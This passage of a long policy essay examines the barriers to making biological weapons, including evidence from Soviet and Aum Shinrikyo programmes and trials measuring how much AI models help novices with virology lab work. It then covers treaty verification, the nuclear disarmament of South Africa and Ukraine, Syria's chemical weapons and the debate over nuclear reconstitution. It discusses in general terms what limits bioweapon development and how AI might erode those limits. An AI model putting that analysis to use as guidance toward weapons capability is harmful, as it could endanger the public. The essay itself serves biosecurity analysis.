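### Why instructions weren't enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, looked at the same history to find out how hard biological weapons were to make. Her book, *Barriers to bioweapons*, draws on extensive interviews with people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. She found that development was slow and expensive, and rarely achieved what governments expected, however much they spent.

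Tucker writes in his review that the American programme had "finally reached fruition" when Nixon ended it, while Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) titles her book's chapter on it "scientific progress, operational failure". Both can be right if the scientists had met their technical goals but the armed forces still didn't have a weapon they could rely on. In that case, Nixon gave up less than the size of the programme suggests.

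The Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* traces the belief that biological weapons are easy to make to a bad comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear material is scarce, so analysts treat access to material and equipment as the main obstacle. Because biological equipment has many peaceful uses and is commercially available, they concluded that no obstacle was left.

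The best evidence against this conclusion comes from the Soviet programme. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the factory needed five years to produce it. Its staff made little progress until a team from the institute came to work beside them. They then spent three more years adapting the process to the factory, and the finished weapon differed from the original. She reports that factory production of smallpox also required the designers on site.

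The Stepnogorsk factory had money, equipment, samples and written instructions, and its staff could ask the designers for help. It is a closer parallel to Collins's laser than most nuclear programmes are, because the staff didn't have to invent anything. But they had to produce a weapon in quantity and to military standards. Somebody planning one small attack could accept a much worse weapon, just as a country building its first nuclear bomb can accept a crude one.

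Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that some knowledge is held by a team as a whole, with no member knowing all of it. People who work together learn whom to ask, how their jobs fit together and what usually goes wrong. When a team splits up, its members keep their own skills, but most of this shared knowledge is lost.

If she is right, governments can remove some know-how long before the experts retire. Splitting a weapons team among ten civilian laboratories would immediately weaken what the team knows how to do. Saddam Hussein may have understood this, since he often kept groups of nuclear scientists together when he moved them to new jobs.

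Secrecy makes these problems worse, because people pass on skill by talking and a covert programme has to limit who talks to whom. In an earlier article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found that small programmes in South Africa and in the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo met the same obstacles as large ones.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had money, property and members with scientific degrees. In the first half of the 1990s it tried several times to spread disease or toxins in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died as a result. The group then turned to nerve gas, and its attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands.

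The failure fits Ouagrham-Gormley's account, because the group chose staff for loyalty and worked in secret with little outside advice. But the group also used the wrong strain in at least one attack. Scientists who later examined bacteria from that attack found a strain that doesn't cause disease in people, so the attack would have failed even with perfect technique. Choosing the right strain depends largely on explicit knowledge rather than practised skill, and better advice might have corrected the mistake.

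Aum is also a single case from 30 years ago. It shows that wealth and a few graduates weren't enough to make an effective biological weapon in the early 1990s, and that a group that fails with one weapon may succeed with another.

### Can people now buy the skill?

Many biosecurity researchers think that the barrier to making biological weapons is falling. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out that genetic sequences are widely available and that anyone can buy basic laboratory kits online for a few hundred dollars. Companies also sell laboratory work as a service, which, like the kits, is a form of black-boxing.

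AI systems might go further by answering questions as they come up. Jasper Götting, of the biosecurity organization SecureBio, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a combined answer and searching for the pieces. A baker's apprentice can read about dough for a week, but it helps more to have someone look at the dough and say what is wrong with it.

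Language models do very well on written tests of this kind of advice. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times reports that leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took. Novices using language models scored 28 per cent, and recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Since the novices scored only about half as high as the best models, they must often have asked the wrong question or rejected a good answer.

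Other computer-based tests also show large gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on a varied set of tasks related to biosecurity. Those given several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

Robots can replace some of the handwork. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, the model GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments and an automated laboratory carried them out. The project reduced the cost of making a harmless test protein from $698 to $422 a gram. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) explains that people chose the problem and set the limits of the experiments. They also improved some of the materials, so not all of the saving came from the model.

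In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange described AI-designed viruses that infect only bacteria and that worked in the laboratory. He then discussed "the end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". The viruses are impressive evidence about design, but experienced scientists made and tested them, so we can't infer how well a beginner would have done.

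Ouagrham-Gormley replies that even perfect instructions convey only explicit knowledge, not practical skill, and that beginners can't tell when a model is wrong. She adds that analysts have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would remove the need for expertise. Those earlier predictions should make people cautious, but they don't settle the matter, because language models, unlike earlier tools such as kits, can answer questions.

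### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, one AI model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems. But a written test can't measure what people can do in a laboratory. The post's author helped run an experiment to find out whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

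For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, and nobody taught them the techniques. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed a core series of three of these tasks.

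Four of the people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the sequence, compared with five of those without them (6.6 per cent). Both rates were far below expectations.

| Completing the core sequence | Internet alone | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

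With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

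Participants who used the models came to think them less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without them became more confident that the models would have helped. Both groups said the most useful resource was YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work.

More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, although researchers had expected this to be difficult without a mentor. Some supposedly tacit skills may be easier to learn from videos and repeated attempts, without a teacher, than experts think.

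The trial was also easier than real life in several ways. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, participants could practise each part separately, and nobody had to work in secret. But participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study outside their sessions, whereas a determined person could take years.

### What went wrong, and what has changed

The trial used models from mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Much better models have appeared since, so it matters whether the novices failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models' advice was bad.

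In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organization RAND looked at this in November 2026 by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with choosing the right materials from a list, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as getting this right, of whom 12 went on to complete the task. But many of the 56 had also requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method.

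That raises the success rate for the practical part from 12 in 56 (21 per cent) to 12 in 29 (41 per cent). People who made good choices on the computer may also have been more careful at the bench, so correcting everyone else's choices might not have produced the same rate. Still, a large share of the failures happened before manual skill mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and they expect future trials to find a larger benefit.

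This weakens the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge will remain a barrier. But most of the 29 who started correctly still failed, and a model can't give someone steady hands, even if its answers are always right.

A newer test suggests that models also still lack some of an experienced scientist's judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents records from 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the scoring criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. The test comes from a company, Gamow Labs, and scores answers against what each laboratory decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

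No later randomized trial in a laboratory seems to have reported results. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either Reflection's new model or a competitor's. Those using Reflection's model scored lower. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the company said its laboratory trials were at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, called the evidence that AI provides real-world help mixed. It cited one recent study that found substantial assistance on tasks chosen to resemble parts of acquiring a biological weapon, and earlier studies that found little or none.

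Even a large effect on skill might not increase the danger proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which models made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with a doubling of the chance that people would cause an outbreak. Presumably they thought that most people who could do the work wouldn't want to cause an outbreak, and that those who did would face other obstacles.

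### The talks on verification

The convention's members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and its own defensive research.

Finding cheats would be difficult because so many innocent sites have equipment that could make biological weapons. Suppose one of 1,000 laboratories and factories is secretly making them. Inspectors would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time at the guilty site, but also 2 per cent of the time at an innocent one. If they visited every site, they would raise about 20 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 26 would be correct. If they revisited the suspicious sites with the same error rates, about 62 per cent of the second alarms would be correct. In practice a second visit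 would help less, since a site that looks suspicious for an innocent reason will probably still look suspicious.

Ouagrham-Gormley thinks inspections would be worth having even if they never caught anyone. She writes that in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, the threat of a visit by inspectors or police could make a programme stop work, move its equipment and perhaps destroy documents and stock. Such interruptions badly disrupt biological work because living material is sensitive to handling. She also favours export controls, which force a secret programme to combine equipment from different suppliers and solve the resulting problems.

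Her argument depends on the skill being hard to acquire. An interruption sets a team back much further if the team needed five years to make the process work than if it can restart the process in a month with a machine and a language model.

In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including its provisions on compliance and verification. The American government welcomed the decision in a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

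In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI-based verification system. *The Invisible Inspectors*, a Malone News newsletter article that supports the idea, describes software that would search scientific papers, purchases and genetic databases for signs of secret work. Software could monitor far more places than inspectors can visit, but it would also generate more false alarms, and someone would still have to check the alarms on site. The convention gives nobody the right to do that without the host government's consent.

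## Assurances and disarmament in South Africa and Ukraine

Nixon could give up biological weapons without trusting the Soviet Union because he thought the United States was better off without them whatever its rival did. Few governments with nuclear weapons think this way. Many say they would prefer that nobody had the bomb, but they don't want to be the only ones without it.

South Africa and Ukraine both gave up nuclear weapons in the 1990s. South Africa had built its own and had no nuclear-armed neighbour. Ukraine inherited part of the Soviet arsenal, and Russia, the country it feared most, kept thousands of warheads.

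### How much trust disarmament takes

Suppose two rival countries both have nuclear weapons. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one of them, in invented units. The other country has the same preferences.

| | Rival disarms | Rival keeps its weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Country disarms | 4 | 0 |
| Country keeps its weapons | 3 | 2 |

In this assurance game, both countries do best if both disarm. A country that expects its rival to disarm should disarm too, because it gets 4 rather than 3. If it expects its rival to stay armed, it should keep its own weapons, because it gets 2 rather than 0. Two countries that would both prefer to disarm can therefore stay armed indefinitely because neither trusts the other.

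If *p* is the probability that the rival disarms, then on average disarming is worth 4*p* and keeping the weapons is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Disarming is therefore better only if *p* is above 2/3.

| Version of the game | Value of disarming | Value of keeping | Trust needed to disarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4*p* | 2 + *p* | *p* above 2/3 |
| Being cheated costs less (0 becomes 1) | 1 + 3*p* | 2 + *p* | *p* above 1/2 |
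| Keeping alone is worth more (3 becomes 5) | 4*p* | 2 + 3*p* | No level is enough |

Inspections and slow rebuilding could produce the second version. If inspectors discover a secret programme while the cheat is still years from finishing a bomb, the honest country has time to respond. In the third version, each country would most like to be the only one armed, so it keeps its weapons even if it is certain that its rival will disarm. Reducing the harm from being cheated doesn't change that. The reward for cheating has to fall below 4, for example through sanctions or the threat of an attack.

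The political scientist Robert Jervis made this kind of analysis well known in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978). He compared governments to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each is tempted to leave and chase a rabbit. He argued that countries cooperate more readily when they lose less by being exploited and gain less by exploiting others.

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) argues that a country can come to trust a rival whose preferences it doesn't know if the rival makes a sacrifice that a trustworthy government would probably make and an untrustworthy one probably wouldn't. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy. A trustworthy rival would admit inspectors 80 per cent of the time, and an untrustworthy one 20 per cent of the time. If the rival admits them,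 the chance that it is trustworthy rises to 80 per cent, which is enough to justify disarming in the original game if trustworthy rivals always disarm and others never do. A speech in favour of peace wouldn't change the country's estimate, because either kind of government could give one.

The problem gets harder with more countries. Nine now have nuclear weapons, so each has eight others to worry about. If each of the eight had an independent 90 per cent chance of disarming, the chance of all eight doing so would be about 43 per cent. To reach the two-thirds threshold, each would need a chance of about 95 per cent. Their decisions wouldn't be independent, since one refusal would probably lead to others and a joint treaty might persuade several at once. But a government has to consider its least trustworthy rival as well as the average one.

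### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa began work on nuclear explosives in the 1970s, at first supposedly for mining and construction. By the end of the decade its leaders wanted a deterrent, because Cuban troops had arrived in neighbouring Angola with Soviet support and the apartheid government had few allies. In a crisis, the government planned to tell Western governments privately about its bombs, hoping that they would intervene on its side, and then perhaps to test one openly. It didn't plan to use the bombs in battle.

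F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ended the programme within months. The threat had mostly gone by then, because Cuba had agreed to withdraw from Angola, South Africa was leaving Namibia and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation, which secret bombs would have made harder. Many people suspect that the white government didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. The timing fits this motive and the others equally well.

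Engineers took the bombs apart before South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. The government signed an inspection agreement that September. According to a Belfer Center account of the verification, South Africa didn't mention the weapons programme in the list of nuclear material it gave the IAEA in 1991.

De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. He said South Africa had planned seven bombs and completed six, which is why some accounts say seven and others six.

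### How the inspectors checked the past

The inspectors had begun work in November 1991, before they officially knew of any bombs. Three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, call the task complex in *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*. The inspectors had to compare old operating records with the material that remained, and they needed access to plants that had already closed. After de Klerk's announcement, the agency added nuclear weapons specialists to the team and widened its task to include the weapons programme.

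South Africa invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to every site connected with its nuclear weapons programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The inspectors estimated how much highly enriched uranium the country could have produced and compared it with what they found. They also watched workers disable two shafts that had been dug in the Kalahari Desert for nuclear tests. The agency found no sign that South Africa had hidden any material or kept any part of the programme.

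The government had already destroyed much of the evidence. *South Africa: New IAEA Role Developing*, a notice written soon after the disclosure, reports the government's claim to have destroyed every component of the weapons programme, including drawings and computer software. Destroying drawings makes it harder to build another bomb, but also to prove how many there were. A country that wants others to believe it has disarmed should probably let inspectors see its records before destroying them.

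The inspectors could manage without the drawings because the programme was small. If a country has produced enough material for 20 bombs and inspectors can reconstruct its output to within 5 per cent, they might miss enough for one bomb. If it has produced enough for 5,000, they might miss enough for 250. The United States, which has one of the largest arsenals, reported in 1996 that its records showed 2.8 tonnes more plutonium than it could find in its stock. By the IAEA's usual measure that is enough for about 350 bombs, although most or all of the difference probably came from poor measurements and old bookkeeping.

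South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programmes received much less scrutiny than its nuclear programme. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* points out that international inspectors verified only the end of the nuclear programme, after South Africa had already dismantled it. When police arrested Wouter Basson, the former head of the chemical and biological programme, in 1997, they found trunks of the programme's documents that the government had supposedly disposed of.

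### The uranium and the experts

South Africa melted down the uranium from its bombs and stored it at the Pelindaba nuclear centre, under IAEA inspection. Outside estimates put the remaining highly enriched uranium at roughly 220 kilograms, enough for several bombs. The country used some of its stock to make medical isotopes but later switched to uranium unsuitable for weapons. South Africa refused repeated US requests to give up the rest. In November 2007 armed intruders broke into Pelindaba and reached a control room, but not the uranium.

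Roughly 1,000 people had worked on South Africa's nuclear weapons. Some found other work in the arms and nuclear industries, but many lost their jobs. A group of former employees reportedly threatened to reveal secrets unless the state gave them better severance pay. In the early 2000s, a South African firm in A. Q. Khan's network also used its engineering skill to build equipment for Libya's secret enrichment plant. In 2007, a South African court convicted a German engineer for his part in the deal.

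South Africa removed its bombs, workshops and drawings but kept material and people that would have helped it build more. Later governments haven't tried to build any. Ritchie distinguishes a disarmed state's capacity to rearm from its intention, and South Africa's intention seems to have changed far more than its capacity. The African National Congress had opposed the bomb under apartheid, and in office it treated disarmament as a source of prestige. In a 2001 government statement published by the news site Polity, South Africa called itself the only country to have unilaterally destroyed its nuclear weapons capability.

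The assurance game doesn't describe South Africa's decision to disarm well. None of its neighbours had nuclear weapons, so de Klerk didn't need a promise from another nuclear power to disarm. Once the threat from Angola had faded, the weapons had drawbacks and hardly any use. South Africa is good evidence that a country can dismantle a small arsenal and satisfy inspectors afterwards, but much weaker evidence that a country facing a nuclear-armed rival would do the same.

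### What Ukraine had

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads for long-range missiles and bombers on its territory, along with several thousand shorter-range weapons. Writers often call this the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Ukraine had physical possession of the weapons, took over the bases, and required many of the troops to swear loyalty to it. It couldn't order a missile launch because Moscow kept the codes, but by some accounts it could have blocked one.

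The shorter-range weapons had all gone to Russia by May 1992. Ukraine's parliament wanted security commitments, money and compensation before giving up the rest. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for dismantling and receive fuel for its nuclear power stations in return. The United States also promised aid.

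Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994. On the same day in Budapest, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum with it. They promised to:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence
- refrain from economic coercion
- seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffered aggression involving nuclear weapons
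- not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, except if it attacked them in alliance with a nuclear-armed state
- consult each other if questions arose about these commitments.

None of the signatories of the Budapest Memorandum promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a military commitment like the one the United States had made to its NATO allies. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking it, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council.

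The last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. By 2012 the country had also given up its remaining highly enriched uranium, so it would have needed to produce or obtain new material for a bomb.

### 2014 and 2022

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and then supported an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum. American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, didn't join them. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that declared Crimea's referendum on joining Russia invalid. Russian officials argued that they had broken no promise, partly because they hadn't threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. But Russia had also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

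On 24 February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions but didn't fight, partly because of Russia's nuclear arsenal. The war was still going on in November 2026, when the Associated Press reported that Ukraine's relations with the United States had deteriorated badly.

### Was disarming a mistake?

Many Ukrainians think their country should have kept its nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993, before Ukraine agreed to give them up, that Russia would one day try to reconquer it and that only a nuclear deterrent could reliably prevent this. His prediction about Russia looks much better now than it did then. In 2023 Bill Clinton, who as president had pressed Ukraine to disarm, said he felt terrible about it, and that Ukrainians didn't believe Russia would have invaded if they had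 kept the weapons.

The other reading is that Ukraine never had a usable deterrent to give up. Its engineers would have had to replace the control systems or take the warheads apart and rebuild them. Ukraine had a large missile industry and many capable scientists, but no plants for making or maintaining warheads, and its inherited warheads would age. The missiles' long range also made them poorly suited to targets in nearby parts of Russia. The economy was collapsing, the country depended on Russian energy, and both Russia and the United States were determined that it should disarm.

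The claim that a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have been safe in 2022 may be right, but it doesn't explain how Ukraine would have survived the 1990s while trying to gain control of the weapons. Ukraine already had the nuclear material, usually the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, so a determined Ukraine could probably have built a working weapon eventually. But Russia would have had a strong reason to attack before Ukraine succeeded, and Western governments might have imposed sanctions instead of helping.

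A third possibility is that Ukraine was right to disarm but accepted too little in return. Its negotiators asked for stronger, legally binding commitments, but the United States refused. Ukraine could perhaps have held out for more money or promises of weapons, though its bargaining position was weakening as the warheads aged.

The payoff table also doesn't describe Ukraine's situation, because Russia was never going to disarm. Ukraine needed a reason to believe that Russia wouldn't exploit being the only one of the two with nuclear weapons. Inspections couldn't provide that reason, because inspectors can count warheads but can't check what a future president will want in 20 years.

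President Volodymyr Zelensky said shortly before the 2022 invasion that if consultations failed again, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole settlement of 1994. In October 2024 he said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, but he then denied that Ukraine was building a bomb. That December, Ukraine's foreign ministry called the 1994 memorandum a monument to short-sightedness. North Korea had drawn a similar lesson from Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. When NATO began bombing Libya in 2011, the North Korean foreign ministry described the disarmament agreement as a trick to leave the country defenceless.

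These governments all had reasons to make these statements. Ukraine wanted to join NATO, and North Korea wanted to justify weapons it already had. Kazakhstan also gave up an inherited Soviet arsenal and received similar assurances, and Russia hasn't invaded it. But a government deciding whether to disarm is likely to pay more attention to the worst case, which is now Ukraine, than to the average one.

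### Inspecting chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, gives its members much more than each other's promises to disarm. Each member must declare its chemical weapons and the factories that make them, destroy both under international supervision, and let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspect its chemical industry. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory, though none has done so.

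Together the members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stock, and the OPCW announced that it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Countries with large arsenals had accepted a treaty that put the same duties on all of them, and most had come to doubt that the weapons were worth keeping. Disarmament still took 26 years, partly because the old munitions were dangerous to destroy.

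The Chemical Weapons Convention has not eliminated the know-how to make chemical weapons. Members may keep small quantities of the most dangerous chemicals for research and protection, and their chemical industries employ people with closely related skills. An industrial country that left the treaty could probably make chemical weapons again fairly soon. The convention relies on members not wanting to make them and on the chance that inspectors would notice if they did.

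The Chemical Weapons Convention can't guarantee that its members will comply or that every country will join. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against a former spy, Sergei Skripal, in Salisbury, England, and the OPCW, which oversees the convention, confirmed which poison the attackers had used. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies both accusations. Egypt and North Korea never joined the convention, and Israel signed but didn't ratify it.

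### Syria's missing declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In January 2026, the OPCW confirmed that all the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014 had since been destroyed (OPCW, 2026). In May, it reported that inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities (OPCW, 2026).

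But the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors questioned it from 2014, and Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to a member.

The inspectors learned much more after Assad fell in December 2024. In 2025 they made seven trips to Syria, inspected 23 suspected sites, collected more than 6,000 documents and interviewed at least nine witnesses, Ammon News reports. Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports more than 100 suspected sites, in addition to 26 that Syria had declared. The OPCW also began reassessing the entire old programme, including by interviewing former chemical weapons experts (OPCW, 2026).

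In May 2026 the organization announced that it had found dozens of undeclared weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Newsday describes them as chemical bombs and rockets left over from Assad's rule. Later that year Syria began destroying the newly found materials. Its UN envoy, quoted by L'Orient Today, called this the first such destruction on Syrian soil in more than a decade.

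Before 2024, inspectors in Syria removed most of a large stockpile and warned other governments that Syria was hiding something, but they couldn't find the rest while Assad was obstructing them. South Africa's government, by contrast, wanted the inspectors to believe it and opened its sites. Inspections are most convincing when the host government cooperates, and a refusal to cooperate is often the clearest warning sign inspectors can report.

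Detecting cheating early also doesn't make a country much safer in the assurance game unless somebody can use the warning to stop it. Syria lost its votes in the OPCW, and the United States launched air strikes after chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018, but Assad still kept chemical weapons.

### Could know-how deter cheating?

The American writer Jonathan Schell argued that nuclear knowledge could make disarmament safer, though most writers treat it as an obstacle because people can't erase it. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that countries dismantle their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. A country that cheated would expect its rivals to rebuild too, so it would gain little.

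A reader's letter in The New York Review of Books summarizes the proposal and mentions Schell's hope that countries could rearm in about a month. The British scientist Solly Zuckerman replied that no country could do this after getting rid of all its weapons, and that the nuclear powers were unwilling to try. According to a 1984 review in Peace Calendar, Schell also saw a benefit in the delay. Missiles can start a nuclear war within minutes, but countries that had to build the weapons first would have months or years to prevent one.

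Schell returned to the argument in *Reaching Zero*, published in The Nation in 2010. He wrote that the knowledge that helps one country cheat would also let others "respond in kind". He thought their conventional forces would be enough, so they might not need to rearm. He also wanted governments to treat building a nuclear weapon as a crime against humanity, because a ban would have to last as long as the knowledge did.

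In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the ability to rebuild would make a disarmed world more dangerous, one in which "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." He pointed out that no country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented and used them before the war ended. In another major war, every government would expect its enemies to rearm and would try to do so first. The first to succeed could bomb its rivals' laboratories or demand their surrender. Former nuclear powers would therefore keep emergency plans to rebuild and lists of foreign sites to attack.

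He also doubted that inspectors could find all the nuclear material. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, and he thought a government that hid some would face little risk except from a whistle-blower. He thought a responsible government would make sure it had material available in a crisis, and would have to assume that others had done the same.

Schelling's conclusion depends partly on how quickly countries could rebuild. He thought India might need only a few weeks. That is plausible for a country that has recently disarmed, but less so once its specialists have retired. Christopher Ford, an American official who had worked on disarmament under President George W. Bush, examined this question more closely.

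### Ford's doubts about rebuilding

Ford reached Schell's idea independently. In Ford (2009), *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security*, he recalls hearing that the United States could dismantle more of its reserve warheads because it expected to be able to make new ones quickly. In Geneva in February 2007, he wondered whether the same reasoning could apply all the way to zero warheads. He called the idea "countervailing reconstitution", and the Bush administration began promoting it publicly that spring.

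Decades before South Africa and Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons, a 1946 American report on international control of atomic energy proposed spreading internationally run nuclear plants among countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals could seize the plants on theirs.

Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, distinguishes between the ability that any country with nuclear power stations would retain and a deliberate programme to stay ready to rebuild weapons. Besides knowledge, a deliberate programme would need factories, trained people and money for decades, all without producing weapons. Governments would be tempted to spend the money on something else. They would also have to spread the facilities out, since an enemy could otherwise stop the rebuilding by destroying one essential plant.

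Relearning would also be a problem. In a passage from the longer paper, quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, Ford warns that a new generation that had never made or tested a warhead might find it almost impossible to rebuild present American ones quickly and reliably. Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, says that new American models needed an average of six test explosions.

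Foreign Policy In Focus took Ford's warning as good news because forgotten skills would make it harder for anyone to rearm. But a country might be able to rearm without reproducing its old warheads. Ford notes that crude bombs aimed at cities would be easier to rebuild than an arsenal designed to destroy protected military targets.

### Who would finish first?

Slow rebuilding doesn't necessarily leave the victim worse off. If the victim starts to rebuild as soon as it discovers the cheating, the cheat has a monopoly for the detection delay plus any extra time the victim needs. The figures below are invented.

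| Cheat needs | Victim needs | Victim discovers it after | Time left to stop the cheat | Cheat alone has the bomb for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 36 months | 36 months | 6 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| 36 months | 60 months | 6 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| 2 months | 36 months | 1 month | 1 month | 35 months |

If both countries take equally long to rebuild, the length of the cheat's monopoly depends only on how soon the victim discovers the cheating. Slower rebuilding then helps, because it leaves more time for diplomacy, sanctions or conventional force. The last row shows the most dangerous case, which hidden plutonium and a secretly trained team could create.

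Unequal rebuilding speeds also create the race that worried Schelling. In an excerpt published by the Hudson Institute, Ford observes that a country that expects to rebuild more slowly than its rival has a reason to start sooner in a crisis. The rival can reason the same way and start sooner still. He also worried that if one country decided to rebuild, many others would follow.

Schell and Schelling were in effect disagreeing about the payoffs in the assurance game. The ability to rebuild makes disarming safer because it reduces the harm from being cheated. But it also makes cheating faster. If the first country to rebuild could force the others to stop, being the only country with weapons might be worth more than 4, and no amount of trust would be enough. The danger Schelling described would be greatest soon after disarmament, while the difficulty Ford described would grow as weapons scientists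 retired.

Schell's idea seems more useful for reducing arsenals than for abolishing them, because a country with a few hundred warheads left doesn't have to win a race to rebuild. Ford concludes in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010) that the ability to make new weapons can replace some of the warheads that countries now keep in reserve, even if it can't safely replace the last ones.

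Ford also reports a view that the remaining problems might solve themselves, because countries that trusted each other enough to reach zero would fear a race less. But Schell's proposal was attractive because it offered a way to disarm before such trust existed. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) likewise argue in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* that preventing nuclear war depends more on politics than on the number or type of weapons.

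### Arms control in 2026

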